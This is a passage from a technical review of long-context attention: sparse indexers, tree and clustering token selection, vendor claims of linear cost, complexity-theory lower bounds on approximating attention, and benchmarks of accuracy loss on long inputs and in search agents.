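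The indexer has to score every earlier token to find the best 2,048. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) splits the computation into two terms. Attention over k selected tokens takes work proportional to N × k × d, which grows linearly with context length N. The indexer's work still grows quadratically, in proportion to N² × h × e, where h is its number of heads, typically four, and e is the length of its short vectors, but it takes less computation than full attention.

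Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, supply enough detail to work out how much this saves. Their indexer selects whole blocks of 128 tokens, 16 for each query, and so also arrives at 2,048 tokens. The model has 64 query heads, four key-value heads and a head length of 128. Full attention needs 2 × 64 × 128 × N² = 16,384N² operations per layer. With index vectors of 128 numbers, which reproduce the paper's own total, the sparse version needs

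$$512N^2+67{,}108{,}864\,N$$

This method needs 16 times less computation than full attention at 128,000 tokens and 28.4 times less at a million tokens, where the indexer accounts for 89% of the remaining computation. The saving can never exceed 16,384/512 = 32 times, however long the text gets.

The measured speedups were smaller, at 14.2 times for prefill and 7.6 times for decode at a million tokens on an Nvidia H800, because sorting the scores and fetching scattered blocks from memory take time that a count of operations leaves out. Accuracy held up well in a comparison of two models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens, one with full attention and one converted to sparse attention partway through. After further training on long texts, the sparse model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens and the full one 72.0. On HELMET, another long-context benchmark, the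 sparse model scored 45.9 and the full one 46.5. Those tests stop at an eighth of the length at which Lai and colleagues measured speed, and they still list a gap in long-context retrieval among the problems to solve.

Later designs reduce the indexer's computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) alternates between two types of layer. One merges every few tokens into a single cache entry (four, according to Kubicek and colleagues) and selects among the entries. The other merges far more tokens into each entry and scores all the entries. Both also keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model does 27% as much arithmetic per generated token as V3.2 and needs 10% as much cache, although it uses more parameters per token. *IndexCache* saves work by reusing one layer's selection in other layers. Kubicek and colleagues point out that each of these steps reduces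 the indexer's computation by a constant factor but doesn't change how it grows with context length.

The constant is large enough to matter at current context windows. Lufkin and colleagues report that indexing takes 60–90% of the time in sparse layers at lengths near a million tokens. At 10 million tokens, Kubicek and colleagues found that it took 98% of the prefill time in one layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from Z.ai. That layer would have been 58 times faster if indexing had taken no time.

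### Searching a tree

To reduce attention's computation by more than a constant factor, a method has to rule out most tokens for each query without scoring them individually. Two papers from October 2026 attempt this by scoring groups of tokens. Lufkin and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra call their method Zyphra Hierarchical Attention.

It first cuts the text into chunks of C consecutive tokens. Whether a chunk deserves a closer look depends on the total weight its tokens would get, which in logarithmic form is

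$$F(q)=\log\sum_{j}\exp\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Computing F exactly would require scoring every key in the chunk, so the method estimates it. F is a convex function of q, so a plane that touches it at one point never rises above it. The method learns up to 16 reference queries and for each one stores the plane that touches F there, as one averaged key and one extra number. To estimate F for a new query, it takes the highest value these planes give at that query. When C chunks are complete, it summarizes their summaries in the same way to make a node one level up. With C = 4 and six levels, a node at the top covers 4,096 tokens.

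For each query, the method scores the nodes at the top of the tree, turns the scores into estimated shares of attention, and keeps the smallest set of nodes whose shares add up to a threshold p, such as 0.95. It then scores only the children of those nodes, and so on down to individual tokens. Finally, it adds the first token, as an attention sink, and the unfinished chunk at the end, and runs ordinary attention over all of these tokens. The number of tokens selected is not fixed in advance. On RULER, looking up a single fact in repetitive filler took about half as many tokens as the typical task, and counting words took about 1.6 times as many.

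Only the reference queries need training. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they total 81,920 numbers, and a billion tokens were enough to train them. At lengths up to 256,000 tokens, the six-level version scored 93.3% on RULER while reading 1–6% of the cache, compared with 96.0% for full attention. It matched full attention on reasoning and coding tests. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which has no position signals, lost more on retrieval.

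The method is sensitive to the threshold because its effect compounds at each level of the tree. With p = 0.7 at each of six levels, as little as 0.7⁶ ≈ 12% of the estimated attention may survive to the bottom. In that setting, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 93.1% to 44.0%. Raising p towards 1 as the tree gets deeper would prevent the loss, but the query would then keep nearly every branch, and computation would become quadratic again. Lufkin and colleagues say that the method can stay both accurate and subquadratic only if the number of tokens a query needs grows more slowly than the text. They found that pattern in six fiction books up to 256,000 tokens, but it was less regular in Nemotron and may not continue at a hundred million tokens.

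Zyphra projected its method's running times from the hardware's limits and did not release optimized code. By that calculation, the method becomes faster than full attention at 48,000 tokens and faster than MiniMax's sparse attention at 480,000. The headline speedups are for a billion tokens. A straight line on a logarithmic chart from the crossover points to those speedups gives a rough estimate of the projected speedup at 10 million tokens, about 25 times over full attention and 5 times over MiniMax's.

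### Clustering keys by meaning

Chunks of neighbouring tokens have a weakness, which is that one relevant token can disappear in the summary of an irrelevant passage. Latent Sparse Attention, by Kubicek and colleagues at the London start-up Prefrontal AI and ETH Zurich, groups tokens by content instead. It works as follows:

1. Shrink each key to 64 numbers, scale it to length 1, and add up every four neighbouring keys.
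2. For every 512 tokens, merge the most similar of these sums step by step until 64 buckets are left, with eight tokens in each on average.
3. Store the centre of each bucket and the positions of its tokens.
4. For each query, score the centres of all the buckets, take the best 1,024, and open them in order until they yield 4,096 tokens.
5. Add the first four tokens and the most recent 512, and run ordinary attention on all of these.

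This flat version is still quadratic. At 10 million tokens, every query scores about 1.25 million centres. A tree version groups the buckets into larger and larger ones and keeps at most 2,048 at each level, so the number of scores per query grows only with the logarithm of the length.

| Method and baseline | What it speeds up | Context | Speedup | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Sparse Attention, flat, against GLM-5.3-Flash's own sparse attention | Prefill, one layer | 10 million | 22.7× | Measured |
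| Same | Decode, one layer | 10 million | 4.6× | Measured |
| Same | Time to first token, whole model | 10 million | 2.2× | Measured |
| Latent Sparse Attention, flat, against full attention in Qwen3.8-27B | Prefill, one layer | 10 million | 72.4× | Measured |
| Same | Decode, one layer | 10 million | 42.5× | Measured |
| Same | Time to first token, whole model | 10 million | 9.2× | Measured |
| Latent Sparse Attention, tree, against GLM-5.3-Flash's own sparse attention | Prefill, one layer | 100 million | over 90× | Projected |
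| Zyphra Hierarchical Attention against full attention | Decode, attention in one layer | 1 billion | 373–417× | Projected |
| Zyphra Hierarchical Attention against MiniMax Sparse Attention | Decode, attention in one layer | 1 billion | 52–58× | Projected |

The gain for the whole model is much smaller than for one layer, because only the global attention layers get faster. Still, Qwen3.8-27B took 76 minutes to produce its first token from a 10-million-token input with full attention, and about 8 minutes with the new method. The one-layer prefill gain over GLM's own sparse attention also depended on hardware, falling from 22.7 times to 12.5 times on Nvidia's newer B300 chip. At a million tokens, the time to first token on GLM-5.3-Flash improved by 9% to 51%, depending on how the servers divided the work.

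Accuracy at 10 million tokens is harder to judge. The models' advertised limit is one million, and the team used only 20 prompts per task beyond that length. Qwen3.8-27B scored 63.9 on RULER with the flat method and 59.9 with full attention, a gap that sampling error could explain. With the flat method, GLM-5.3-Flash stayed within 3 points of its score with its own sparse attention up to a million tokens. It then fell up to 8 points behind, but was within 4 at the longest length tested.

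The tree version makes search subquadratic, but it is currently less accurate. On GLM-5.3-Flash at 10 million tokens it scored 55.8 on RULER, against 66.8 for the flat version, and Kubicek and colleagues expect it to become faster in prefill only beyond that length. The best measured results therefore come from the flat version, which is still quadratic but with a very small constant. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) applies a tree to a small Qwen model, where the tree needs three levels at 131,000 tokens and four at 2 million.

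### Subquadratic's claims

Subquadratic says it has removed the quadratic term altogether. The company launched in May 2026 with $29 million and a model that offered a 12-million-token window, as Dotson (2026) reports in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model...*. Its models choose tokens by content, as DeepSeek's do, but the company says the compute for both choosing tokens and attending to them grows linearly with length.

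Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (June 2026) reported 64.5 times less computation than full attention at a million tokens, and a 56-fold speedup over FlashAttention-2 on a single layer. The model found a hidden fact in 98% of tests at 12 million tokens and scored 99.1% on RULER at 128,000 tokens. To build the model, Subquadratic converted an existing open-weight model and trained it on about a trillion more tokens of long text. Appen, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, independently verified the benchmark results.

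In December, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) raised the claimed saving to 575 times at 4 million tokens, the new model's limit. Savant scored 92.6% on RULER at that length. On benchmarks that can also be run on other models, it was competitive with smaller commercial models. It scored 84.5% on AA-LCR, which requires reasoning across documents, against 82.2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, and 66.4% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, against 71.0% for Sonnet. Alex Whedon, the chief executive, told Dotson that the context window starts at 4 million tokens rather than 12 million so that customers can get used to it.

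There are reasons to doubt how much these numbers show. Finding one hidden fact is the easiest long-context test, so the RULER result at 4 million tokens is much stronger evidence than the needle result at 12 million. A speedup on one layer can shrink in a whole model, as it did for Kubicek and colleagues, from 22.7 times to 2.2. Operation counts also leave out the time spent fetching data. The announcements do not explain how the model finds relevant tokens without scoring the others, which is the step where the tree methods lose accuracy. The June announcement refers readers to a technical report for that explanation.

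Savant's response times are a partial check. Its first token arrives after 10.28 seconds for a million tokens and after 45.00 seconds for 4 million, which is 4.4 times as long. The wait would be 4 times as long if cost were linear and 16 times as long if it were purely quadratic. But a quadratic indexer with a small constant can also look linear up to some length. In Kubicek and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3-Flash's time to first token only about doubled between 512,000 and a million tokens, then rose 25-fold between one million and 10 million. Timings at 10 million tokens or more would show whether Subquadratic's models behave differently.

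### What open models use, and one laboratory's return to full attention

Among leading open-weight models, pure full attention has become less common:

| Model | Attention |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 series (2025–26) | Full attention in every layer |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Sliding windows in some layers, full attention in others |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next (2026) | Linear attention in three quarters of the layers, full attention in the rest |
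| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Learned selection of single tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Learned selection of compressed entries, alternating with full scoring of heavily compressed ones |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | Learned selection in some layers, linear attention in others |
| MiniMax M3 (2026) | Learned selection of blocks |

MiniMax appears twice because it went back to full attention for the M2 series and then changed course again. Its post *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025) explains why it gave up its earlier hybrids with linear attention. On the standard benchmarks of the time, including LongBench, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. The engineers built a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. However, they could not tell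 whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses the test missed. Finding out would have taken a lot of the computing power that linear attention was supposed to save.

The post also gives practical reasons. Linear attention was far more sensitive to rounding errors, which had already caused trouble in the reinforcement learning of an earlier model. Prompt caching needed new solutions. A server can cut a KV cache back to the point where two prompts diverge, but it cannot remove the later tokens from linear attention's running sum without a saved copy from that point. In theory, linear attention becomes more efficient than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but the software of the time did not come close to achieving this.

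MiniMax also tried to convert a pretrained model to a mix of full attention and sliding windows, but performance dropped noticeably as the context grew. The engineers concluded that attention heads specialized in retrieval develop early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. This may partly explain why retrofitted models do so badly in Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues' tests.

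In the post, MiniMax predicted that linear and sparse attention would become more useful as texts grew longer and hardware improved more slowly. Many readers still took the post as proof that efficient attention was a dead end. Scholak (2025), whose team builds hybrid models, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said so. Within eight months of the post, MiniMax had published its own sparse attention and released M3 with it. The new design saves computation but not memory, because it still stores every token's key and value.

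## Whether quadratic cost can be avoided in principle

The methods that stayed closest to full attention's accuracy still score every pair of tokens, though with less computation, while the tree searches that don't score every pair lost accuracy. Perhaps engineers haven't yet found a method that is both fast and accurate, or perhaps none exists. Complexity theorists have studied this question by proving lower bounds, which show that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain amount of time.

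The lower bounds on attention concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast and accurate on every possible set of queries, keys and values, including sets that no text would produce. They are also conditional, because each assumes a conjecture about another problem. Most assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which was disproved in October 2026. Much of what these bounds established seems to follow from a weaker conjecture that is still open.

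### Small scores make attention easy

Alman and Song, in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), showed that the time needed to approximate attention depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. They considered n tokens whose vectors have dimension proportional to log n, with no entry larger than B in absolute value. If B is well below √log n, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in near-linear time. If B is about √log n, no truly subquadratic algorithm can do so, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

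The threshold lies there because of how softmax turns scores into weights. Suppose one key scores s and the other n − 1 keys score 0. That key gets half the weight when eˢ = n − 1, so s has to be about ln n, which is 13.8 for a million tokens. Alman and Song divide scores by d, so no score exceeds B². When B is well below √log n, every score is well below log n, and no single token can outweigh all the others. The output is then an average spread over many tokens, which is easy to approximate.

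Their algorithm replaces the exponential with a polynomial. A polynomial of a dot product splits into parts that depend only on the query and parts that depend only on the key. With vectors of two numbers, for example,

$$(q\cdot k)^2=q_1^2k_1^2+2q_1q_2k_1k_2+q_2^2k_2^2$$

As in linear attention, the algorithm can sum the key parts once and reuse the sums for every query, but Alman and Song choose the polynomial so that the error provably shrinks like a power of 1/n.

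This is of little use for current models. Their heads often use vectors of length 128, while log n is only 14 to 20 for a million tokens, depending on the base of the logarithm. The number of terms in the polynomial rises steeply with vector length. At length 128, a polynomial of degree 4 already has about 12 million terms, more than most contexts have tokens.

### How a fast attention algorithm would find close pairs

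The lower bound comes from a reduction, which is a way of solving one problem with an algorithm for another. Here, an attention algorithm would be used to solve closest pair, the problem of picking one vector from each of two lists of n binary vectors so that the two differ in as few positions as possible, or nearly as few. Rubinstein proved in 2018 that, if SETH holds, no truly subquadratic algorithm can do this for vectors whose length is a large enough multiple of log n. So if a fast attention algorithm could be used to find close pairs quickly, SETH would be false.

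Attention scores can encode the distances. The reduction first extends each vector with a copy that has its 0s and 1s swapped, so that exactly half of the entries are 1s. If two such vectors of length d differ in h positions, their dot product is (d − h)/2. For the query 1100, the key 1100 is at distance 0 and scores 2, the key 1010 is at distance 2 and scores 1, and the key 0011 is at distance 4 and scores 0. When one list supplies the queries and the other the keys, the n² scores encode the distances between all pairs, and the closest pair has the highest score.

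An attention algorithm outputs one weighted average per query rather than this table, and a single close key may be hard to notice in that average. Alman and Song therefore add dummy keys with a known score, and give the real keys a value of 1 and the dummies 0. The output for a query is then the share of its attention that goes to real keys, and a close key raises that share.

In their construction, the dummies outweigh the real keys so heavily that a close key changes the output only by an amount that shrinks like a power of 1/n. The theorem therefore rules out only extremely precise algorithms. It left open a linear-time algorithm with an error of n⁻¹⁰⁰, which for 1,000 tokens is 10⁻³⁰⁰, far too small to matter in any model.

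*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, by Haverbeck and colleagues, closed this gap in September 2026. They set the dummies' score between the scores of close and far keys. In a simplified version with 1,000 keys and one dummy, suppose every far key scores at least 13.8 below the dummy and every close key at least 6.9 above it. The far keys together then have at most 1,000 × e⁻¹³·⁸ ≈ 0.001 times the dummy's weight, while one close key has at least about 1,000 times the dummy's weight. The output is at most about 0.001 if the query has no close key and at least about 0.999 if it has one, so an algorithm can be wrong by 0.49 and still distinguish the two cases. Repeating the test for a few different definitions of "close" finds the closest pair.

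Haverbeck and colleagues proved that, under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.5 for values between 0 and 1, or a relative error below 1, on all inputs. An algorithm can trivially achieve the first bound by always answering 0.5 and the second by always answering zero. Their theorem applies at the same threshold as Alman and Song's, with d proportional to log n and entries of about √log n. If either quantity grows more slowly, near-linear algorithms can give almost exact answers.

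### Preparing the cache does not help either

A server might accept quadratic time for prefill if it could then organize the KV cache so that each generated token took little time. Haverbeck and colleagues considered algorithms that can spend any polynomial amount of time processing the keys and values before seeing a query. Under SETH, no such algorithm can guarantee a nontrivial approximation in truly sublinear time per query, meaning n^(1−q) for some constant q above 0.

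Haverbeck and colleagues also considered a task closer to learned selection. Instead of computing the average, the algorithm only has to return a small set of keys that receives a fixed share of the attention, say 30%, and some single key is guaranteed to receive that much. The same lower bound holds, although this task looks easier. The proof needed an extra step because a closest-pair problem may contain many equally close vectors, which would split the attention between them and break the guarantee. The extra step is to make several copies of the keys and shift each key by a random amount, so that with high probability one close key dominates in at least one copy.

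### What the refutation of SETH removed

SETH is about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for v variables satisfies a formula whose clauses contain at most k variables each. Trying every choice takes about 2^v steps. According to SETH, no algorithm can do substantially better than this for all k. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for any fixed k, as roughly

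$$2^{O\left(v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than v, so the algorithm refutes SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis together.

The bounds that assumed SETH therefore no longer rule anything out by themselves. But Lance Fortnow, who wrote the blog post, points out that the consequences researchers drew from SETH could still be true.

The refutation doesn't provide a fast attention algorithm either. The reductions turn a k-SAT formula into a closest-pair problem and then into an attention problem, so a fast attention algorithm would give a fast k-SAT algorithm, but not the reverse.

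### The orthogonal vectors conjecture

The orthogonal vectors problem links k-SAT to closest pair. Given two lists of n binary vectors, the task is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no 1 in the same position. For example, 1100 is orthogonal to 0011 but not to 0110. The orthogonal vectors conjecture states that no truly subquadratic algorithm solves this problem for every vector length proportional to log n.

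In 2005, Williams showed how to turn k-SAT into this problem. His reduction splits the v variables into two halves and lists all 2^(v/2) assignments to each half (about a million for 40 variables). Each assignment becomes a vector with a 1 for every clause it leaves unsatisfied. If a vector from one list shares no 1 with a vector from the other, their assignments together satisfy the formula. An algorithm that found such a pair in time n^(2−ε) would solve k-SAT in about 2^(v(1−ε/2)) steps. SETH rules this out, so it implies the conjecture.

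The new k-SAT algorithms work from the formula, and a million arbitrary vectors generally don't come from a formula with 40 variables, so those algorithms can't be applied to them. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, noted in November that the new results are not known to give a truly subquadratic algorithm for orthogonal vectors, and that the conjecture is still open. The best known algorithm, for vectors of length c log n, takes time n^(2−1/O(log c)). That is faster than n² for any fixed c, but the exponent approaches 2 as c grows, so the algorithm doesn't refute the conjecture.

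The conjecture has less support than it had a year ago. SETH implied it, but that argument no longer supports it. Chukhin also uses a reduction that turns the search for a hyperclique, a fully connected group of vertices in a network whose links join three or more vertices at a time, into an orthogonal vectors problem. The hardness of hyperclique search would therefore have been another reason to believe the conjecture, but *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), which appeared in November, disputes that hardness. A related conjecture, that finding three numbers that sum to zero takes quadratic time, was refuted in October by an algorithm that runs in time n^1.9992.

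As that last case shows, a refutation might make little practical difference. At a million tokens, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save about 1% of the computation, even if the new algorithm had no extra overhead.

Some unconditional evidence supports the conjecture. Chukhin proved that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers can't substantially beat exhaustive search on the orthogonal vectors problem when the vectors' length is a large enough power of log n. General algorithms can do much more than such circuits, so this doesn't rule out a faster general algorithm. For general circuits, nobody has proved even a lower bound that grows faster than linearly for any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A proof that attention needs quadratic time, without assuming a conjecture, therefore seems far away.

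### Which bounds on attention can be rebuilt

Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, observe that Alman and Song's reduction goes through the orthogonal vectors problem. The bound therefore holds under the orthogonal vectors conjecture, even though SETH has been refuted.

They also give their own bound, based on maximum inner product, the problem of finding the largest dot product between a query x and any of n vectors y. Their reduction uses the vectors y as both keys and values, and multiplies the queries by β, which grows with log n. Attention then returns an average of the vectors y, weighted heavily towards those with the highest scores, meaning their dot products with x. The dot product of this average with x is a weighted average of the scores, and it lies within (ln n)/β of the largest one. For 1,000 vectors, β is 80 and the gap is at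 most 0.09. Because all the scores are whole numbers, rounding gives the exact maximum.

Under the randomized version of the conjecture, which covers algorithms that make random choices, this reduction shows that attention needs essentially quadratic time whenever d grows with n, however slowly, provided entries may be as large as a power of n. Alman and Song's bound needs longer vectors but holds even with much smaller entries, which are more realistic.

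Haverbeck and colleagues state all their bounds under SETH alone, but their main result should also hold under the orthogonal vectors conjecture. They start from the same closest-pair theorem as Alman and Song. In *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, Chen and Williams (2018) showed that several problems, including orthogonal vectors, maximum inner product and approximate closest pair, are either all solvable in truly subquadratic time or none of them are.

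The bound for prepared caches should carry over too, by a standard trick. Suppose that some algorithm could prepare m keys in time m^p and then answer each query in time m^(1−q). To solve a closest-pair problem with n queries and n keys, split the keys into n/m groups, prepare each group, and put every query to every group. The total time is

$$\frac{n}{m}\left(m^{p}+n\,m^{1-q}\right)=n\,m^{p-1}+n^2m^{-q}$$

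With m = n^(1/p), this becomes n^(2−1/p) + n^(2−q/p). That is truly subquadratic, so it contradicts the hardness of closest pair. The same argument should cover sparse retrieval, assuming the randomized conjecture. These are inferences from combining the papers, and the versions of the theorems based on orthogonal vectors still need full proofs.

The trick depends on a limit on preparation time. Nobody has shown whether a polynomial-size index could answer queries in truly sublinear time if build time were unlimited. Chen and Williams describe this as a long-standing open question for approximate nearest-neighbour search, and prove it equivalent to the same question for partial match, which means searching a database with some positions in the query left blank.

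If someone found a truly subquadratic algorithm for orthogonal vectors, the equivalence would give fast algorithms for closest pair and maximum inner product. Nobody has shown that such an algorithm would also give a fast one for attention, which has to add up the contributions of all keys and not just find the best one. Huang and Chen list a version of this problem, for vectors of fixed length, as open.

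### Short vectors

The quadratic lower bounds apply only to vectors whose length grows with n. For any fixed vector length d, Huang and Chen found a subquadratic algorithm that is accurate on every input. It runs in about n^(2−2/(⌊d/2⌋+1)) time, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. This improves on the exponent of 2 − 1/d that Gupta and colleagues had achieved.

| Vector length d | Earlier exponent | Huang and Chen's exponent |
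|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.83 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.86 | 1.5 |
| 128 | 1.992 | 1.969 |

A key whose score is far below the maximum contributes almost nothing, so the algorithm only needs the keys whose scores are within a margin proportional to log n of the top score. When the vectors have two dimensions, the keys are points in a plane, and the polygon around them has a corner or edge that lies furthest in the query's direction. The relevant keys lie near that part of the boundary, so the algorithm can find them by binary search and add up their contributions using precomputed sums. After preparing a fixed set of keys in near-linear time, it can answer each new query in time that grows only with powers of log n.

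For four or more dimensions, a better exponent would also improve on the best known algorithm for maximum inner product, which no one has beaten since the 1990s. Many models use a head dimension of 128, for which the exponent is 1.969. At a million tokens, that exponent would reduce computation by a factor of about 1.5 compared with quadratic attention, but hidden constants and logarithmic factors would probably cancel the gain.

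Fixed-length algorithms may still work for some long vectors. If all of a head's 128-dimensional keys lie in a plane or a three-dimensional space, the problem reduces to that smaller dimension, and near-linear time is possible.

### Why a method can still work on real text

A worst-case bound means that every fast algorithm fails on some input, but that input need not be a novel or a body of program code. The reductions produce keys that encode arbitrary binary vectors, possibly with nothing to indicate where the close ones are. The keys a trained model computes from text are not arbitrary, because neighbouring tokens tend to be about the same thing and tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar keys.

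A fast method has to use such regularities. It must be able to predict which keys matter to a query with less computation than a full scan. Concentrated attention alone is not enough, because the bound in the last theorem by Haverbeck and colleagues holds even when one key receives nearly all of a query's weight. Tree and clustering methods for selecting tokens assume either that relevant tokens sit near each other in the text or that similar keys fall into the same bucket. Where the assumption fails, the method overlooks tokens that full attention would have used. Testing on a sample of texts cannot rule out such failures on other texts, and under the conjecture no proof can rule them out for all inputs.

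The bounds also ignore constant factors. A method that scores every pair with a thirtieth of the usual computation is still quadratic, so the bounds don't rule it out. They also concern the computation of a given attention operation, whereas a model trained from the start with a different mechanism only has to do the task, not reproduce that operation.

For some tasks, a conditional lower bound on running time applies to any model. Suppose a context contains n short documents and the task is to find the two that share the most words. If each document is a binary vector with a 1 for each word it contains, the number of shared words is the dot product, so the task is a maximum inner product problem. Huang and Chen's reduction shows that a single attention operation with suitable weights can find the best match for every document. But Chen and Williams' equivalence implies that, if the orthogonal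 vectors conjecture holds, no truly subquadratic algorithm can do this for all collections. In 2025, Alman and Yu reached a similar conclusion about document similarity, as a limit on state-space models and other fast alternatives to transformers.

More training can't remove this limit, because it applies to the total computing time whatever the weights are. Writing out intermediate steps helps only if those steps bring the total time back up to nearly quadratic. The theorem doesn't give the length at which the failures begin, and a fast model might handle every collection users actually submit. But if Subquadratic's models do run in linear time and the conjecture is true, for large enough n there are collections in which they can't find the most similar pair and a transformer with full attention could.

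## Why accuracy falls on long inputs

A model that can process a long input may still use it badly. Researchers use the term context rot for a fall in accuracy as the input grows, even though the task is no harder. In many tests, a longer input also brings more facts to combine or more steps to follow, so a drop in accuracy on those tests isn't necessarily context rot.

### Early findings

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, drew wide attention to the problem by showing that the models of the time answered less accurately when the relevant information was in the middle of a long input.

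*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Its needle tests varied only the amount of text around a hidden sentence. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the question was less similar to the hidden sentence. The position of the sentence made no notable difference in these tests.

Distractors, meaning sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question, lowered accuracy more. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor was enough to reduce accuracy, four reduced it further, and the effect grew with input length. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order, and the researchers had no explanation. In a more realistic test,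 the models answered questions about old chats much better when given only the 300 or so relevant tokens than when given the full history of about 113,000.

The three researchers work at Chroma, which makes software that picks out relevant passages for a model to read, so the result suits the company's business. However, they published their code. The models they tested are now more than a year old.

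### What current models can and cannot do with long inputs

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes state tracking from recall, where the answer is a fact in the text, and from pattern learning, where the model has to infer a regularity from many examples. Its benchmark, published in October 2026, has six state-tracking and six pattern-learning tasks. In one state-tracking task, the model reads a description of 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, followed by thousands of swaps, and has to say where the balls on one table ended up. In one pattern-learning task, the model sees a strong chess player's recent games and has to predict that player's next move in a new position.

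The team tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and five commercial models on 512,000 as well. At that length, the commercial models were close to perfect on recall, but on three of the state-tracking tasks they often did no better than simple guessing strategies, such as naming random cups. The scores below show how performance changed up to 128,000 tokens, in standard deviations above or below the average of all models at all lengths.

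| Model | State tracking, 8,000 | State tracking, 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 | Pattern learning, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open weights) | 0.31 | −0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Guessing strategies | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

The large falls in state-tracking accuracy are partly due to the task itself, because a longer input contains more swaps, and one missed swap can spoil the answer. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to use code and limited their reasoning to about 16,000 tokens. Pattern learning is a cleaner test of context rot because more examples should make the task easier, so any fall in accuracy comes from the models. The fall was small for the best models.

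Between plain recall and these tasks lies retrieval with several similar targets. In the MRCR benchmark, a long conversation contains near-identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. Yen and colleagues ran a version with four such targets on open-weight models:

| Model | Recall, 8,000 | Recall, 128,000 | MRCR, 8,000 | MRCR, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 99.2% | 98.4% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
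| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 99.1% | 91.1% | 62.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.2% | 52.6% | 75.1% | 19.9% |

Kimi Linear held up best, and it is a hybrid with recurrent layers, so a model evidently doesn't need full attention in every layer to hold up. Several other models, including Qwen3.5-35B, scored zero on MRCR at every length, even at 8,000 tokens, so length can't be the reason they failed.

Agents show steeper declines. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet, and kept the instructions the same while enlarging the environment from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of tasks at 8,000 tokens, 45.3% at 96,000 and 14.7% at 256,000. GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 21.3% over the same range. Opus accepts only 200,000 tokens, so it lost part of its history in the largest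 environments, but GPT-5.2 accepts 400,000. Some of the decline reflects extra work, since a larger environment can contain more exams and one wrong entry fails the whole task. But the agents also became less thorough, as their number of tool calls stopped rising beyond about 96,000 tokens even though there was more to read.

### Search agents that stop early

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (June 2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues studied how such runs end. They tested four open-weight models, each with a context window of 200,000 tokens or more, on three benchmarks of hard research questions. Each agent searched and read pages for up to 100 turns. A language model classified the runs by how they ended, and its labels matched those of human experts in 98.7% of 300 runs.

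As runs grew longer, accuracy dropped sharply, and agents most often either said they couldn't find the answer or gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt. Both happened long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these two ways.

Hard questions lead to long searches, so this pattern could appear even if length did no harm. Xia and colleagues therefore ran each question five times. Many runs ended early even on questions that the same model had answered correctly in most of its other attempts. Among runs of similar length, early endings were also more common when more of the previous steps had failed. Telling the agent to keep searching barely helped, reducing the figure for GLM-4.7 only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

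Replacing the history with a summary worked much better. When the agent summarized its progress every time the context reached 32,000 tokens, early endings on BrowseComp fell to 1.4% and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%. The average number of tool calls rose from 28 to 63, and 41.6% of runs now ended without an answer, so much of the gain came from searching longer. On benchmarks where agents seldom stopped early, Xia and colleagues could match or beat these methods with the same number of tool calls. They ran the ordinary agent several times, discarded the runs that ended in doubt, and chose among the rest.

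### How softmax dilutes a relevant token

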